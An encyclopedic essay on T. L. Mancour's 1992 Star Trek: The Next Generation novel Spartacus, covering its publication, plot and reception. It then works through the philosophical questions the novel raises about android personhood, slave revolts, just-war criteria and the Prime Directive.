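# Spartacus (1992): T. L. Mancour's Star Trek novel about escaped android slaves

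## The book and its story

*Spartacus* is a science fiction novel by the American writer T. L. Mancour. Pocket Books published it in February 1992 as number 20 in a line of paperbacks that continue the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. A starship crew stops to help a damaged vessel and finds that everyone aboard is an android, a robot built to look like a person. The androids have fought a war against the people who made and owned them and have escaped, but a fleet arrives to take them back.

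*Spartacus* is a tie-in novel, a licensed book that uses the characters and setting of a series. The television writers could ignore the events of such books, and the novelists generally had to leave the regular characters much as they found them. Readers in 1992 can therefore have had little doubt that the ship and its captain would survive. The androids' fate was less predictable, because Mancour had invented them and could save or destroy them as the story required.

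### The Star Trek background

The series ran from 1987 to 1994 and takes place in the twenty-fourth century, when Earth belongs to the United Federation of Planets, a league of worlds under shared laws. Starfleet defends the Federation and explores space for it. Its flagship, the *Enterprise*, carries about a thousand people, including families. The ship is heavily armed, but in a typical episode the crew is surveying a planet, ferrying an ambassador or answering a call for help when trouble starts.

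Captain Jean-Luc Picard is a cultivated, rather formal man who prefers negotiating to fighting. Victor Grech argues in *Star Trek's Picard* that no other captain in the franchise has more integrity or authority. William Riker is Picard's first officer, and Beverly Crusher is the ship's doctor.

Data, the second officer, is himself an android, built by a human scientist. He is far stronger than the people around him and calculates far faster. In the series as of 1992, he has no emotions, and he studies human behaviour in the hope of becoming more like his human crewmates. He holds a Starfleet commission and gives orders to human subordinates. In the 1989 episode "The Measure of a Man", a hearing ruled that he was not Starfleet's property.

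Starfleet's Prime Directive forbids its officers to interfere in the internal affairs of other societies. The plainest case is a planet whose people have not yet discovered space travel, which Starfleet must leave to develop in its own way. But the rule also covers the laws and civil wars of peoples who have starships, and this is what matters in *Spartacus*. Picard may repair a stranger's ship, but if the stranger turns out to be one party in another planet's war, further help begins to look like taking sides.

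The ship's holodeck also has a part in the story. It is a room that simulates places and people, solid enough to touch, and the crew use it for training and amusement. It can produce a historical figure who can walk around and hold a conversation.

### Publication and author

Pocket Books began publishing its numbered *Next Generation* novels in July 1988, and by the time *Spartacus* appeared it was releasing a new one roughly every two months. Tom Anderson, who surveyed the comics and novels of the period for Sea Lion Press, calls it a golden age for the number of authors at work, if not always for quality. The pace led to some odd repetitions. Anderson points out that in the next book, Bill McCay and Eloise Flood's *Chains of Command*, Picard also faces a dilemma about a slave revolt and the Prime Directive.

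The first edition is a 276-page paperback that cost $4.99. Its cover is by Keith Birdsong, whose signature on the painting is dated 1990. Author Wars' *Spartacus* also lists a British edition from Titan in the same year, at £3.50, and a second Pocket Books printing by 1993. Open Library's *Spartacus* (2021) lists an "Abridged and Adapted edition" from Globe Fearon, an educational publisher, dated June 1994. Simon & Schuster, which owns Pocket Books, published the ebook in September 2000.

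Mancour was born in Flint, Michigan, and was 24 when the book appeared. LibraryThing's *T.L. Mancour* gives the date of birth as 19 January 1968. Little is known about Mancour's family background. Mancour moved to North Carolina in 1978 and took a degree in religious studies at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. An early customer at ThriftBooks' *Spartacus (Star Trek Next Generation 20)* reported looking for another book by Mancour and finding none. After *Spartacus*, the next science fiction titles in SF Encyclopedia's *Mancour, Terry L* date from 2011, when Mancour self-published two sequels to *Space Viking*, a 1963 novel by H. Beam Piper. Since then Mancour has worked mostly on *Spellmonger*, a fantasy series planned to reach thirty volumes or more.

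Simon & Schuster, the publisher, describes *Spartacus* as a New York Times bestseller on its author page, *T. L. Mancour*. *Terry Mancour*, from Podium Entertainment, which publishes the *Spellmonger* audiobooks, applies the phrase to the author rather than to a particular book. Neither gives a week or a position on the list, so for now the only support for the claim comes from companies that sell Mancour's books.

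### The plot

Simon & Schuster's description covers the opening of the story and the threat of battle. Readers' reviews cover the rest, with more detail on the causes of the quarrel than on how it ends.

The *Enterprise* is exploring beyond Federation space and has just come through a long, rough storm when it answers a distress call from a damaged ship, the *Freedom*. Its captain, Jared, says the crew are Vemlans, the people of the planet Vemla, and asks for help with repairs. They say they are refugees and have left destruction behind them. Picard is glad to help.

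The *Enterprise* crew then discover that the Vemlans they have been helping are all androids. Mancour seems to have hidden this well enough, since one Goodreads reader who expected a secret had guessed a different one. According to *Spartacus* (2009), a review on the blog *This Week at the Library*, the two crews still get along well at first, and Picard realises how much more than storm damage is involved only when a fleet of alien ships appears.

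The fleet comes from Vemla, and the Vemlans aboard it are the humanoids who built the androids. Their ancestors or contemporaries (the reviews are vague about the dates) had wanted machines to do the jobs they did not care to do themselves. The androids did those jobs dutifully, and Vemlan society came to depend on them. Meanwhile, the androids were becoming more sentient, which in Star Trek means intelligent, self-aware and conscious. Anne Holly's review *Spartacus, by TL Mancour* (2012) singles out this part of the story because it deals with the drawbacks of too much leisure, entertainment and electronic convenience, a theme Holly had not expected to find in the book.

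The arrangement broke down when the Vemlans began using androids as gladiators and having them killed in an arena for entertainment. The most advanced androids, a fully intelligent and sentient class called "Alpha", responded by leading a revolt, which grew into a war that wrecked part of the planet. Conan Tigard, reviewing the novel on Goodreads, puts the deaths among the native Vemlans at many hundreds of thousands. Afterwards the rebels stole a ship and fled. Another Goodreads reviewer describes the androids aboard the *Freedom* as the leaders of the rebel army, which would make them the people the Vemlans most wanted to catch.

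The Vemlan fleet claims Jared and the others as escaped slaves who belong to Vemla, and it will fight if the *Enterprise* does not stand aside. The Vemlans want to take the androids home, try them for the revolt and execute them, or, failing that, destroy them where they are. The androids would rather die free than go back. Picard has grown to like them, but Federation law does not let him defend them.

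A long standoff follows, most of it talk. Picard continues to mediate between two parties that both make threats and, one reader complains, behave deviously. Andy Stjohn, another Goodreads reviewer, writes that Jared, the android captain, at one point wants to kill everyone aboard the *Enterprise*, for no reason that Stjohn could see. The dominant figure on the Vemlan side is Alkirg, whom the writer Octavia Cade calls a terrible person and a worse leader. She is evidently the "female mission commander" whom a different reader found almost cartoonishly evil and wished to understand better. About halfway through the book, a character named Maran scolds Data, a scene that at least one reader counts among the book's best moments.

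By this stage the androids have a new name, Spartacans, after Spartacus, the gladiator who led a slave revolt against Rome from 73 to 71 BC. The parallel is close, since both revolts began with fighters whose owners had put them into an arena to die. It is also grim, because the Romans crushed the historical revolt and crucified thousands of the survivors.

Spartacus himself appears only briefly, as a holodeck simulation. Data takes one of the Vemlans to meet him, and the gladiator berates the visitor for following a woman, as though serving under her were a kind of slavery. Neither Cade nor Holly has any sympathy for Alkirg, but both object that no character challenges the comparison. Cade adds that the plot does not need it, and that Mancour missed an obvious chance, because people once applied to women the same prejudice that the Vemlans apply to androids.

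Data breaks the deadlock. His idea might produce a peaceful settlement, but the reviewer for *This Week at the Library* warns that it might also drag the Federation into a war with Vemla. Cade describes Data's actions as deliberate manipulation to ensure that the androids survive. The plan seems to succeed. One reader praises Data's solution to what had looked like a guaranteed war, and another notes that the story contains no battles, despite what its cover may suggest. The reviewers who admire the plan do not describe how it works. Tigard had expected Data to join the androids and was surprised that he did not.

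The last pages return to the *Enterprise* for a comic scene in Ten-Forward, the ship's bar. According to one disgruntled reader, Riker gets drunk, climbs on a table and calls for three cheers while Data is attempting a romantic encounter, and everybody laughs. That reader would have ranked the novel among the five best in the series so far if not for its final five pages.

### Reception

Goodreads users rate the book moderately well, at an average of about 3.5 out of 5 from 914 ratings. The most common score is three stars, given in 42 per cent of ratings, and only about one in nine is lower.

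The most common remark in reviews is that *Spartacus* reads like an episode of the series. Most readers mean this as praise, and several wish the producers had filmed it. They have in mind episodes in which the crew argue through a moral problem around a conference table, and a reader who wants space combat will be disappointed. A ThriftBooks customer who thought the novel excellent warns of this, and also found the ending "a tad too pat" after such a long build-up.

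The novel's likeness to television makes it predictable, a drawback Holly states most clearly. Anyone who knows the programme can guess that Starfleet's officers will sort things out, and so will find few surprises. Holly also found the prose overwritten, with long words where short ones would have served, but gave the novel three stars and recommended it to people who enjoy these books. Others thought that the second half dragged, or that it went over arguments the series had already made more briefly.

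Reviewers agree less about the characters. Riker draws the most criticism, and more than one reviewer thought him bigoted or out of character. Daniel Kukwa, a prolific reviewer on Goodreads, extends the complaint to most of the senior officers and finds Data as naive as in the first season, although the character had matured over the years since. Cade, who never much cared for Data on screen, liked him far more in the novel. The usual jokes about his failure to understand slang are mostly absent, and he is interested in what androids might become in their own right, whereas in the series he tries to be human.

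## Whether the androids are persons or property

The androids want Picard to treat them as free, while the Vemlans claim them as property and want them back. To settle the dispute, the characters argue about life, sentience and race, often as though these were a single subject. They are discussing four separate questions, and an android could qualify on one but not another.

### Life, sentience, personhood and peoplehood

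Dr Crusher presses the question of whether the androids are alive, judging by Daniel Kukwa's complaint on Goodreads that she is intransigent about the definition of life. Kukwa does not give her definition, but "The Quality of Life", a television episode that aired later in 1992, shows how hard it is to find a good one. According to Tor.com's *Star Trek* recap (2012), Data begins to suspect that some repair robots are alive after one burns out its own circuitry, apparently to escape an explosion, and mends it two hours later. Crusher offers him the textbook definition: living things take energy from food, grow, adapt to their surroundings and reproduce. They soon notice that this includes fire and crystals but excludes Data. Even a perfect definition would not settle how anyone ought to treat him, since grass is alive and people still mow it.

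The Vemlans deny that the androids are sentient. The word is ambiguous, because philosophers, unlike Star Trek's writers, usually use it to mean just the capacity to feel. Scerri and Grech (2016), in *Sentience in Science Fiction 101*, cite the philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and John Harris, who distinguish having experiences from being aware of oneself as an individual with a past and a future. A mouse probably has experiences but may lack this self-awareness, while an android might conceivably be self-aware in this sense without having experiences.

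The androids claim personhood when they plead for the right to be free. A person has rights and may not be owned. Bortolotti and Harris base personhood on rationality and self-consciousness, regardless of species. The rival approach is to judge a being by its origin. Scerri and Grech describe a fictional example from S. L. Viehl's novel *Star Doc*, in which a tribunal refuses to recognise a cloned surgeon as sentient, and she remains her creator's property. The tribunal's grounds are that she was not conceived naturally, that her creator enhanced her, and that she has never lived freely. The last ground is circular, since her owner kept her from living freely. The Vemlans could use all three grounds against any android they built.

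Kukwa says Picard has a hard time believing that the androids are a race, or a people. The publisher evidently considers them one, because the description on Simon & Schuster's page refers to "the annihilation of an entire race". A people may have claims that no individual has, such as a claim to a home or to self-government, but the dispute over ownership does not depend on whether the androids are a people. If each android aboard the *Freedom* is a person, the Vemlans own none of them.

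### The hearing in "The Measure of a Man"

Mancour's readers probably knew the 1989 episode, written by former attorney Melinda Snodgrass, in which a Starfleet officer took legal action over Data.

Commander Bruce Maddox, a Starfleet expert on robotics, wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids like him. According to Trek Report's *The Measure Of A Man*, Maddox sat on the committee that considered Data's application to Starfleet Academy and was the only member to oppose it, because he believed Data was not sentient. Maddox promises to store Data's memories in a computer during the work. Data refuses because he thinks the facts would survive but the flavour of the experiences would not. Geordi La Forge, the ship's blind engineer, wears a visor that sees better than human eyes, so Data asks Picard why Starfleet does not make every officer exchange their eyes for one. Picard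 looks away, and Data concludes that Starfleet can ask him to undergo the procedure precisely because he is not human.

Data resigns to escape the order, but Maddox answers that Data cannot resign because he is Starfleet's property. Gizmodo's *Am I Not A Man and A Brother?*, a comparison of android law in four fictional worlds, reduces Maddox's position to an analogy with the *Enterprise*'s computer, which nobody would allow to refuse a refit. Captain Phillipa Louvois, the region's legal officer, researches the law and at first agrees with Maddox. Picard demands a hearing. Louvois has no staff, so she has Picard defend Data and orders Riker, Data's friend, to argue for Maddox. If Riker does less than his best, she will rule against Data immediately.

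Riker does his best. He has Data bend a metal bar, removes Data's forearm, and describes him as a machine that a man built to serve human needs. Then he switches Data off and says, "Pinocchio is broken, his strings have been cut," as quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*. It is a horrible moment and nearly wins the case, but it proves less than it seems to. Picard grants that Data is a machine, but replies that humans are machines too, of a different construction, and that humans also create other humans. An anaesthetist can also do something close to switching a human off.

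Picard then turns to what Data packed when he thought he was leaving: his medals, which have no practical use, and a hologram of Tasha Yar, a dead crewmate with whom he had been intimate. Picard calls Maddox and asks what sentience requires. Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. According to *Star Trek* (DeCandido, 2011), another Tor.com recap, Picard quickly proves the first two. He cannot prove the third, but Maddox cannot disprove it. When Picard asks for proof that a human is sentient, Maddox can only call the question absurd.

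During the recess, a conversation with Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, rescues Picard's case. She remarks that many worlds have kept disposable creatures to do their dirty work, and that an army of Datas would be very valuable. Picard sees that she is describing slavery. Back in court, he gets Maddox to say that he means to build hundreds or thousands of androids, as many as Starfleet needs. Picard argues that one Data is a curiosity but thousands would be a race, and that others will judge Starfleet by how it treats them.

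This argument is about the harm a mistake would do, and it does not show that Data is conscious. If Data is property, so is every copy of him, and each copy would have as good a claim to a mind as he has. If they turned out to meet the third criterion, consciousness, Starfleet would have manufactured a race of slaves. Wrongly freeing an unconscious machine would be a much smaller error, because Starfleet would lose some research and labour.

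Louvois seems to accept this reasoning, though she does not state it. She rules that Data is a machine but not Starfleet's property, and that he is free to choose. She says she does not know whether he has a soul, or whether she has one herself. Data immediately refuses the procedure.

Scerri and Grech point out that the hearing produced no formal, legal resolution on whether an android is sentient. Maddox had argued that Starfleet owned Data because Data was not sentient, and Louvois rejected the claim of ownership without ruling on sentience. She also said nothing about other androids. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Science Fiction*, argues that *Star Trek*'s writers made sure viewers could never know whether Data was truly conscious. Later courts in the franchise were similarly cautious. In a 2001 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, a holographic doctor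 wins control of a work he has written, but only because the judge extends the word "artist" in a single law to cover him.

Writers still use Data's case to introduce the subject of conscious machines, as *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off?* does in The Conversation. Readers have begun to draw similar connections with Mancour's novel. One Goodreads reader called it "shockingly prescient" about AI in November 2024, and a year later another judged its philosophical debates at least as valid as they were in 1992.

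### What the novel adds

The race of androids that was only a prediction in 1989 already exists in *Spartacus*, and has existed long enough that its makers cannot easily do without it. Gizmodo's comparison shows why this matters. Starfleet could settle Data's status easily because he was a prototype and no one's living depended on owning him. Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" is closer to the Vemlans' difficulty. Its robot hero wins recognition as a human being after two centuries, but freeing him does not disrupt the economy, because he is one of a kind and the manufacturer has altered its later models so that none will turn out like him. The Vemlans could not recognise androids as persons without recognising their whole labour force as persons.

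The "Alpha" androids who led the revolt were the most advanced, so the others presumably had simpler minds. If personhood depends on mental capacities, perhaps the Alphas qualify and some simpler models do not. Louvois had only one android to consider, so she never had to draw such a line. If a court applied her caution to a whole planet of androids, it would either protect every model about which there was reasonable doubt or require a test of consciousness, which nobody at her hearing could supply.

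Louvois could rule that Starfleet did not own Data, since Starfleet is bound by its own law, but that law does not bind Vemla. Even if Picard were convinced that the androids are persons, he would have no court to hear their case, and the Prime Directive stops him from imposing his view. He therefore cannot settle the moral and legal questions together, as Louvois could with one ruling.

The androids have also killed people, whereas Data was a decorated officer at the time of his hearing. Some readers hold the revolt against the androids. It may well affect what they deserve, but it cannot make them property, any more than a human murderer becomes the property of the victim's family. The revolt is better evidence that they are persons, because malfunctioning equipment does not usually organise an army, steal a ship, and declare that it would rather die than go home.

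### The trial the Vemlans want

The reviewer at *This Week at the Library* notices, in a parenthesis, that it is ironic for the Vemlans to want the androids tried when they deny that the androids are sentient. The remark is a good one, and it needs some extra premises to become an argument:

1. The Vemlans hold that the androids are not sentient.
2. The Vemlans want to try the androids for the revolt and execute them.
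3. A trial makes sense only for someone who could understand the act and choose it.
4. Anyone who can understand and choose in this way is sentient.
5. So the Vemlans' demand for a trial commits them to the view that the androids are sentient, which they deny.
6. No one may own a sentient being.
7. So the androids are not property.

The first two steps of the argument come from the reviewer, and the rest are a reconstruction. The first five steps are meant to show that the Vemlans contradict themselves, and the last two that they have no valid claim to own the androids.

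Slave law is the obvious test, because slave-owning societies put slaves on trial. American law is a better comparison than Roman law. A reader on LibraryThing objects that the androids' condition is closer to the racial slavery of the New World than to Roman slavery, which offered some possibility of freedom. That contrast is a little too sharp, since some American owners freed slaves, but the androids' condition does resemble racial slavery in one important respect, because the Vemlans enslave them for the kind of being they are.

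In February 1788 Madison, in *The Federalist 54*, defended the clause of the proposed United States Constitution that counted three-fifths of a state's slaves towards its seats in Congress. Critics said that slaves were property and should not count at all. Madison, himself a slaveholder, had an imagined Southerner reply that the law treats slaves as part person and part property. It treats them as property when it lets one master sell them to another and makes them work for someone else's benefit. But it also regards the slave as "a moral person", because it protects slaves' lives and limbs, even against their master, and punishes them for violence against others. Madison admitted that the reasoning was "a little strained in some points" but accepted the result.

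A court had to apply the same doctrine in 1859. The Federal Judicial Center's *United States v. Amy* summarises the case of an enslaved woman in Virginia whom a jury convicted of stealing a letter from the mail. The statute applied to "any person", and Amy's lawyer argued that someone whom the law deemed property was not a person. This reverses the androids' argument by using her status as property to shield her from punishment. Chief Justice Roger Taney rejected it. He had denied two years earlier, in the *Dred Scott* case, that Black Americans could be citizens, but he found that Amy was a person for the purpose of sending her to prison. According to the headnotes in the Virginia circuit court's *United States v. Amy*, the Constitution recognises slaves "both as persons and as property", and the penalty was two to ten years.

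A legal system can treat people as property and still prosecute them, as American courts did with enslaved people for generations. The Vemlans' request for a trial therefore does not establish that the androids should be free. That conclusion also requires the principle that no one may own a sentient being, which slaveholders rejected and which the Vemlans do not concede by making that request. The principle is right, but it is a moral claim that needs its own defence.

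The charge of contradiction still holds. Madison's Southerner could hold slaves responsible for violence because he never denied that they had minds, but the Vemlans deny that the androids have them. To be consistent, they would have to say, as he did of slaves, that the androids are persons whom Vemlan law allows them to own. They would then need to explain why anyone outside Vemla should respect that law. Madison's essay gives no reason to, since his Southerner concedes that slaves are property only because the laws have made them so.

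Madison cited the legal protection of slaves as well as their punishment, but the protection was often weak in practice. *The Measure of an Android*, Ted's newsletter essay on the 1989 episode, recalls one of the worst cases. In 1781 the crew of the British slave ship *Zong* threw 132 captives into the sea, and the owners claimed insurance for them as lost cargo. A court at first upheld the claim, but a later hearing overturned the decision. On Vemla, androids were killed as public entertainment, and the reviews mention no law against it. The androids therefore appear to have been liable to punishment, as slaves were, without having even a slave's nominal right to life.

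The Vemlans have one respectable reply, which depends on the double meaning of "sentience". The Conversation's article describes blindsight, a neurological condition in which people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can pick up a pen there when asked. Visual information guides their actions without any experience of seeing. The Vemlans could say that androids likewise understand rules, make plans and choose to kill, all without experiencing anything. A court could then find them responsible and still call them unfeeling. But the Vemlans would be conceding that the androids meet two of Maddox's three criteria, and on the third they would be claiming to know what no one at Data's hearing could establish.

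The Vemlans might also say that the trial is for show. Courts can try defendants they don't consider persons, as European courts once did with pigs. But if the trial is meant to frighten other androids into obedience, the Vemlans are relying on those androids to follow the proceedings and draw the lesson. The masters in the film *Blade Runner* are more consistent. Police there shoot escaped replicants, manufactured slaves who look human, without a trial. The Vemlans' second-best plan, to destroy the *Freedom* where it is, fits what they say about androids much better than the trial does.

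### Whether this crew would have doubted it

Some readers cannot believe that the *Enterprise*'s officers would need to have this argument. Kukwa asks why Picard struggles to see the androids as a race when he had argued the opposite about Data, and why Crusher is so rigid when she is open-minded in the series. The LibraryThing reader found the book uncomfortable because Picard keeps doubting people who are fleeing slavery and dismisses their needs.

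That reader also concedes that Data's personhood is "only somewhat established" at this point in the series, and the best defence of Mancour starts there. Louvois had ruled only on Data. In the 1990 episode "The Offspring", Data builds a daughter and Starfleet tries to take her from him, which it could hardly have done if the ruling had covered androids in general. Picard was also speaking as an advocate in 1989, about hypothetical copies of an officer he knew well, whereas the androids of the *Freedom* are strangers who began by hiding what they were. A captain trying to mediate between them and an armed fleet has some reason not to announce that one side is right.

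This explains why Picard would be careful in his official statements, but not why he would be unsure in private, especially since he eventually sided with Data against an admiral in "The Offspring". We would expect him to believe the androids and regret that he could not act on it. If the novel's Picard really is unsure, Kukwa has a point.

Crusher is easier to defend. Kukwa cites two episodes to show how open she is, but one of them, "The Quality of Life", had not aired when the novel came out. Even in that episode she begins with the textbook definition of life. A doctor can reasonably doubt that Data is biologically alive and still respect him as a colleague who is nobody's property.

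## Whether the revolt was justified and whether Picard may help

If the androids are persons, the Vemlans wronged them by owning them, and they had some right to resist, though not necessarily by any means they liked. A Goodreads reviewer named Nick asks whether the androids are terrorists or slaves, and finds the question more interesting than the novel's answer. They could be both, since they may have used terrorism against the Vemlans who enslaved them.

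Much of the case for the rebels concerns the arena, where the Vemlans had some androids killed for amusement. The Vemlans had built the androids to work and owned them. No reviewer mentions a court that would hear an android's complaint, or any way for an android to earn or buy freedom.

The case against the androids is based on the war. Tigard puts the dead at many hundreds of thousands and calls the androids "murderous beings". Cade likes the novel's sympathetic treatment of them but still writes of terrorist actions. According to Stjohn, the Spartacans admit to crimes, so the charge does not come only from their enemies. They were also not frank with Picard. Holly notes that the destruction they said they were fleeing turns out to be less simple than they told him.

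Philosophers have long judged wars by a set of tests, four of which suit a slave revolt: just cause, last resort, sparing bystanders, and proportion. The traditional list also requires a lawful ruler to declare the war. That test can be left out here because slaves have no ruler except the one they are fighting, so it would condemn every slave revolt.

### Just cause and last resort

A just cause is a wrong grave enough to justify killing to stop it. The gladiator fights were such a wrong if their victims were persons. *This Week at the Library* reports that the "Alpha" androids rebelled when the Vemlans began using androids as gladiators, which leaves open whether the Alphas themselves had to fight. If the Vemlans sent only simpler models to die, the Alphas were defending others, and a Vemlan might answer that nobody was being hurt. The Alphas would still have a just cause in their own enslavement,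 because an owner who holds a person by force has no grounds for complaint when that person uses force to leave.

The two grievances justify different aims. Androids who objected only to the arena could have stopped fighting once the Vemlans closed it, but those who objected to being owned had to overturn an economy that ran on their labour, which was always likely to mean a longer war.

The revolt was a last resort if the rebels had no peaceful course with a reasonable chance of success. They didn't need to try hopeless ones first. Data got a hearing, but Vemlan law evidently gave androids no such chance. In Terry Pratchett's fantasy novel *Feet of Clay* (1996), which SF Encyclopedia's *Slavery* mentions, golems seek their freedom by buying it. This patient approach works only where slaves can get money and owners will sell.

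A strike is the most promising alternative. Vemlan society had come to depend on the androids, so a general strike might have forced the Vemlans to bargain. But owners who believed their workers couldn't think would probably have treated a refusal as a malfunction and repaired or scrapped the machine. The rebels might also have fled sooner, since they eventually escaped in a stolen ship. But one ship could hardly have carried a planet's whole workforce, and leaders who slipped away early would have left the others to the arena. The revolt probably passes this test, but less clearly than it passes the test of just cause, because no reviewer reports that the androids tried anything else first.

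### Bystanders and proportion

Rebels must direct their violence at people who take part in the wrong or fight to preserve it, and must try to spare everyone else. The revolt looks worst by this standard. Tigard, the only reviewer to give a number for the dead, calls them "natives" and doesn't separate soldiers from civilians. But a war that wrecked part of a planet almost certainly harmed children, as well as adults who had never owned an android or gone to an arena.

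Benefiting from android labour was not enough to make someone on Vemla a fair target. A defender of the revolt might say that Vemla had no bystanders because everyone there lived off that labour, but by the same reasoning, a slave who escaped from a Mississippi plantation could justly have killed anyone in Manchester who wore a cotton shirt.

How much blame the androids bear also depends on how the Vemlans died. They bear a great deal if they bombed cities, but much less if many Vemlans starved or fell ill because the androids had stopped running the farms and hospitals, since slaves do not owe their owners continued service. The reviews do not make clear how many died each way, but Cade's word "terrorist" and the crimes the Spartacans admit suggest that at least some attacks hit civilians, and those attacks were wrong however good the cause.

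Proportion requires that the harm not be out of scale with the good the rebels could reasonably expect to achieve. The number of dead does not decide this alone. The American Civil War killed roughly 700,000 soldiers and ended the slavery of nearly four million people, and few people now think emancipation was not worth fighting for. To make the same comparison for Vemla, we would need to know how many androids the rebels hoped to free. All they seem to have gained is the escape of one ship. If they were fighting to free every android on the planet, the decision to fight may still have been reasonable, though the result was a tragedy, but it was unreasonable if by the end they were destroying cities to cover the escape of a single crew.

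The androids were entitled to rebel, and some of them probably committed serious crimes in doing it. People readily accept the same kind of verdict about the Allies in the Second World War, who had an excellent cause and burned whole cities. Any android who ordered the killing of civilians should answer for it, and some of those androids may well be aboard the *Freedom*, since Nick describes its crew as the leaders of the rebel army. But the Vemlans are the wrong people to judge them, because a court of former owners would punish the revolt itself along with any massacres and would be unlikely to try the people who ran the arena.

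Readers disagree about how the novel balances the two sides. Stjohn found the Spartacans hard to support because of their crimes and thought the Vemlans had more of a case. Cade thinks Mancour sympathizes so plainly with the androids that Picard hardly faces a dilemma, though she doesn't consider this much of a fault. A third Goodreads reviewer praises Mancour for making neither side too likeable. These views may be compatible, since Mancour could both want the androids to go free and show them doing serious wrong. However, the crimes Stjohn cites support only part of what the Vemlans want, because they entitle the Vemlans to justice for their dead but not to the return of their slaves.

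### Jared's threat to the *Enterprise*

Jared, the androids' captain, was apparently ready to kill everyone aboard the *Enterprise*, which is the strongest point against the androids. Stjohn, the only reviewer to mention this, says it made no sense and was not justified. No review explains how Jared meant to do it or what he hoped to gain. He cannot have succeeded, since the crew are alive and laughing in the last scene.

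It is hard to think of a reason that would have justified Jared's attack. The case most favourable to him is one in which Picard had decided to hand the androids over for execution. Jared could then have justifiably fought the security officers who came to seize them, because they would have been taking part in a grave wrong. He would still have had no right to kill the engineers who had just repaired his ship, or the children who live aboard the *Enterprise*. If Picard was merely declining to intervene, Jared had no right to attack even the officers, because refusing to rescue someone is not the same as attacking him. While Picard was still negotiating, killing was not a last resort.

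The other androids have the same claim to freedom as before the plan. Their captain's willingness to commit murder does not give the Vemlans a right to own, for example, a mechanic who knew nothing about it. But the rebels justify the war by saying they killed on Vemla because they had to, and that is much harder to believe when their leader would kill a thousand people who had helped him. The plan also gives Picard a good reason to lock Jared up, which he could do while still protecting the rest.

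### The revolt behind the title

The historical Spartacus was a Thracian, from the Balkans, who trained as a gladiator at Capua in southern Italy. In 73 BC he and some seventy others broke out of the school. The Greek biographer Plutarch says they armed themselves with cleavers and spits from the kitchen. Farm slaves and herdsmen joined them until they had an army of tens of thousands, and they beat one Roman force after another. According to Plutarch, Spartacus wanted to lead his followers over the Alps so they could go home, but they preferred to stay and plunder Italy. The Roman general Crassus destroyed the army in 71 BC. Spartacus died in the fighting, and Crassus crucified about 6,000 prisoners along the road from Capua to Rome.

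Mancour's androids resemble these rebels in more than the arena. Each revolt grew into a full-scale war. Both groups had leaders who wanted to escape rather than rule their former masters, and both faced an enemy determined to make an example of them. The comparison extends to their crimes. The Roman historian Sallust describes the rebels raping and killing in Italian towns while Spartacus tried to stop them. The later historian Appian says Spartacus himself sacrificed 300 Roman prisoners in honour of a dead comrade. No account by a slave survives, and these writers had every reason to think the worst of the rebels. Even so, anyone who calls the androids Spartacans as a compliment is comparing them to people with a bloody record.

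The parallel with Spartacus's revolt fails because many of his followers came from Thrace or Gaul and could at least imagine returning, whereas the androids' only home is the planet where they were built and enslaved. The kind of slavery is also different. The LibraryThing reader thought New World slavery was a better comparison and was disappointed that the book "doesn't even approach that issue".

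Haiti would have been a closer match than Spartacus's revolt. In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue, France's richest Caribbean colony, rose against masters who had enslaved them by race. They won their independence in 1804, and the new government then massacred most of the remaining French colonists. The Vemlan fleet is more like the French warships that arrived in 1825 than like Crassus's legions. Those warships came to demand compensation for the property the colonists had lost, including the former slaves themselves.

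### Artificial slaves since *R.U.R.*

Mancour also wrote in a tradition that goes back to *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are artificial people made of living matter, and a company sells them around the world as cheap workers. They rebel and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

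SF Encyclopedia places the play among many stories about manufactured beings struggling for emancipation, including Clifford Simak's android novel *Time and Again*, serialised in 1950, and *Blade Runner*. It suggests that older science fiction often preferred robots and aliens because their suffering was less historically charged than that of human slaves. The LibraryThing reader's objection to Mancour is similar. A few writers took the owners' side. In Poul Anderson's "The Master Key" (1964), the apparent slaves turn out to be intelligent domestic animals, which it would be wrong to free.

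In Čapek's R.U.R., almost nobody is left alive to judge the robots. Mancour starts after the fighting, when the rebels are seeking a stranger's help, and so can ask what an outsider owes to people who have a good cause but have also killed.

### Picard and the Prime Directive

According to the publisher's description on Simon & Schuster's page, Picard must choose between his conscience and the Prime Directive, and between the safety of his ship and the survival of the androids. He would face the second choice even without the Prime Directive, because the Vemlan fleet would still be there.

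What the Prime Directive requires depends on what the androids are. If they are property, the Vemlans are recovering stolen goods, and Picard has no right to stop them. If they are a faction in a Vemlan civil war, he may neither protect them nor catch them for the Vemlans. In practice this neutrality favors the Vemlans, whose fleet needs no help against one damaged ship. If the androids are a separate people, the quarrel is no longer internal to Vemla. Picard could then negotiate with them as with any other people and offer them refuge, though he would not be obliged to fight for them.

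This is why Picard's doubt that they are a race matters, even though it has no bearing on whether anyone may own them. In "The Measure of a Man" he based his argument for calling Data's kind a race on numbers. The androids of the *Freedom* are numerous, but they also share a history, follow their own captain and have left Vemla for good.

The Vemlans are in a weak position to object that any band of rebels could steal a ship and declare itself a nation. They never accepted the androids as members of their society, so they can hardly treat them as rebellious citizens now. The Vemlans can only call the androids stolen property, and that claim fails if the androids are persons.

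Picard's record on television supports both sides. Grech collects remarks in which Picard insists that Starfleet must not impose its values on others, but also his comment that "internal security" is "the age old cry of the oppressor". The comment comes from "The Hunted" (1990), in which a government has altered its soldiers for war and then confined them to a moon. Picard first helps to recapture one of them. When the armed veterans later confront their rulers, he cites the rule against interference and leaves the rulers to face them. He can't resolve the novel's conflict by leaving in the same way, because there the oppressors have the stronger force.

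"Half a Life" (1991) offers a better precedent. Picard grants asylum to a scientist whose society expects him to kill himself at sixty, and his planet sends warships to stop him from leaving. Granting asylum protects the person who asks for it without dictating how his society should live. Picard could offer the androids asylum without first deciding whether they are a people, and could hold any suspected war criminals for a fair trial. His own crew would still be in danger, but the problem is less stark than the publisher makes it sound, since the *Enterprise* can detach its saucer section and send the families away before a fight.

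Picard seems to treat the dispute as Vemla's own affair for most of the book. *This Week at the Library* says Federation law prevents him from defending his new friends. Yet a Goodreads reader says the novel reaches the same conclusion about android rights as "The Measure of a Man". Mancour therefore appears to accept the androids' moral claim while leaving Picard unable to act on it.

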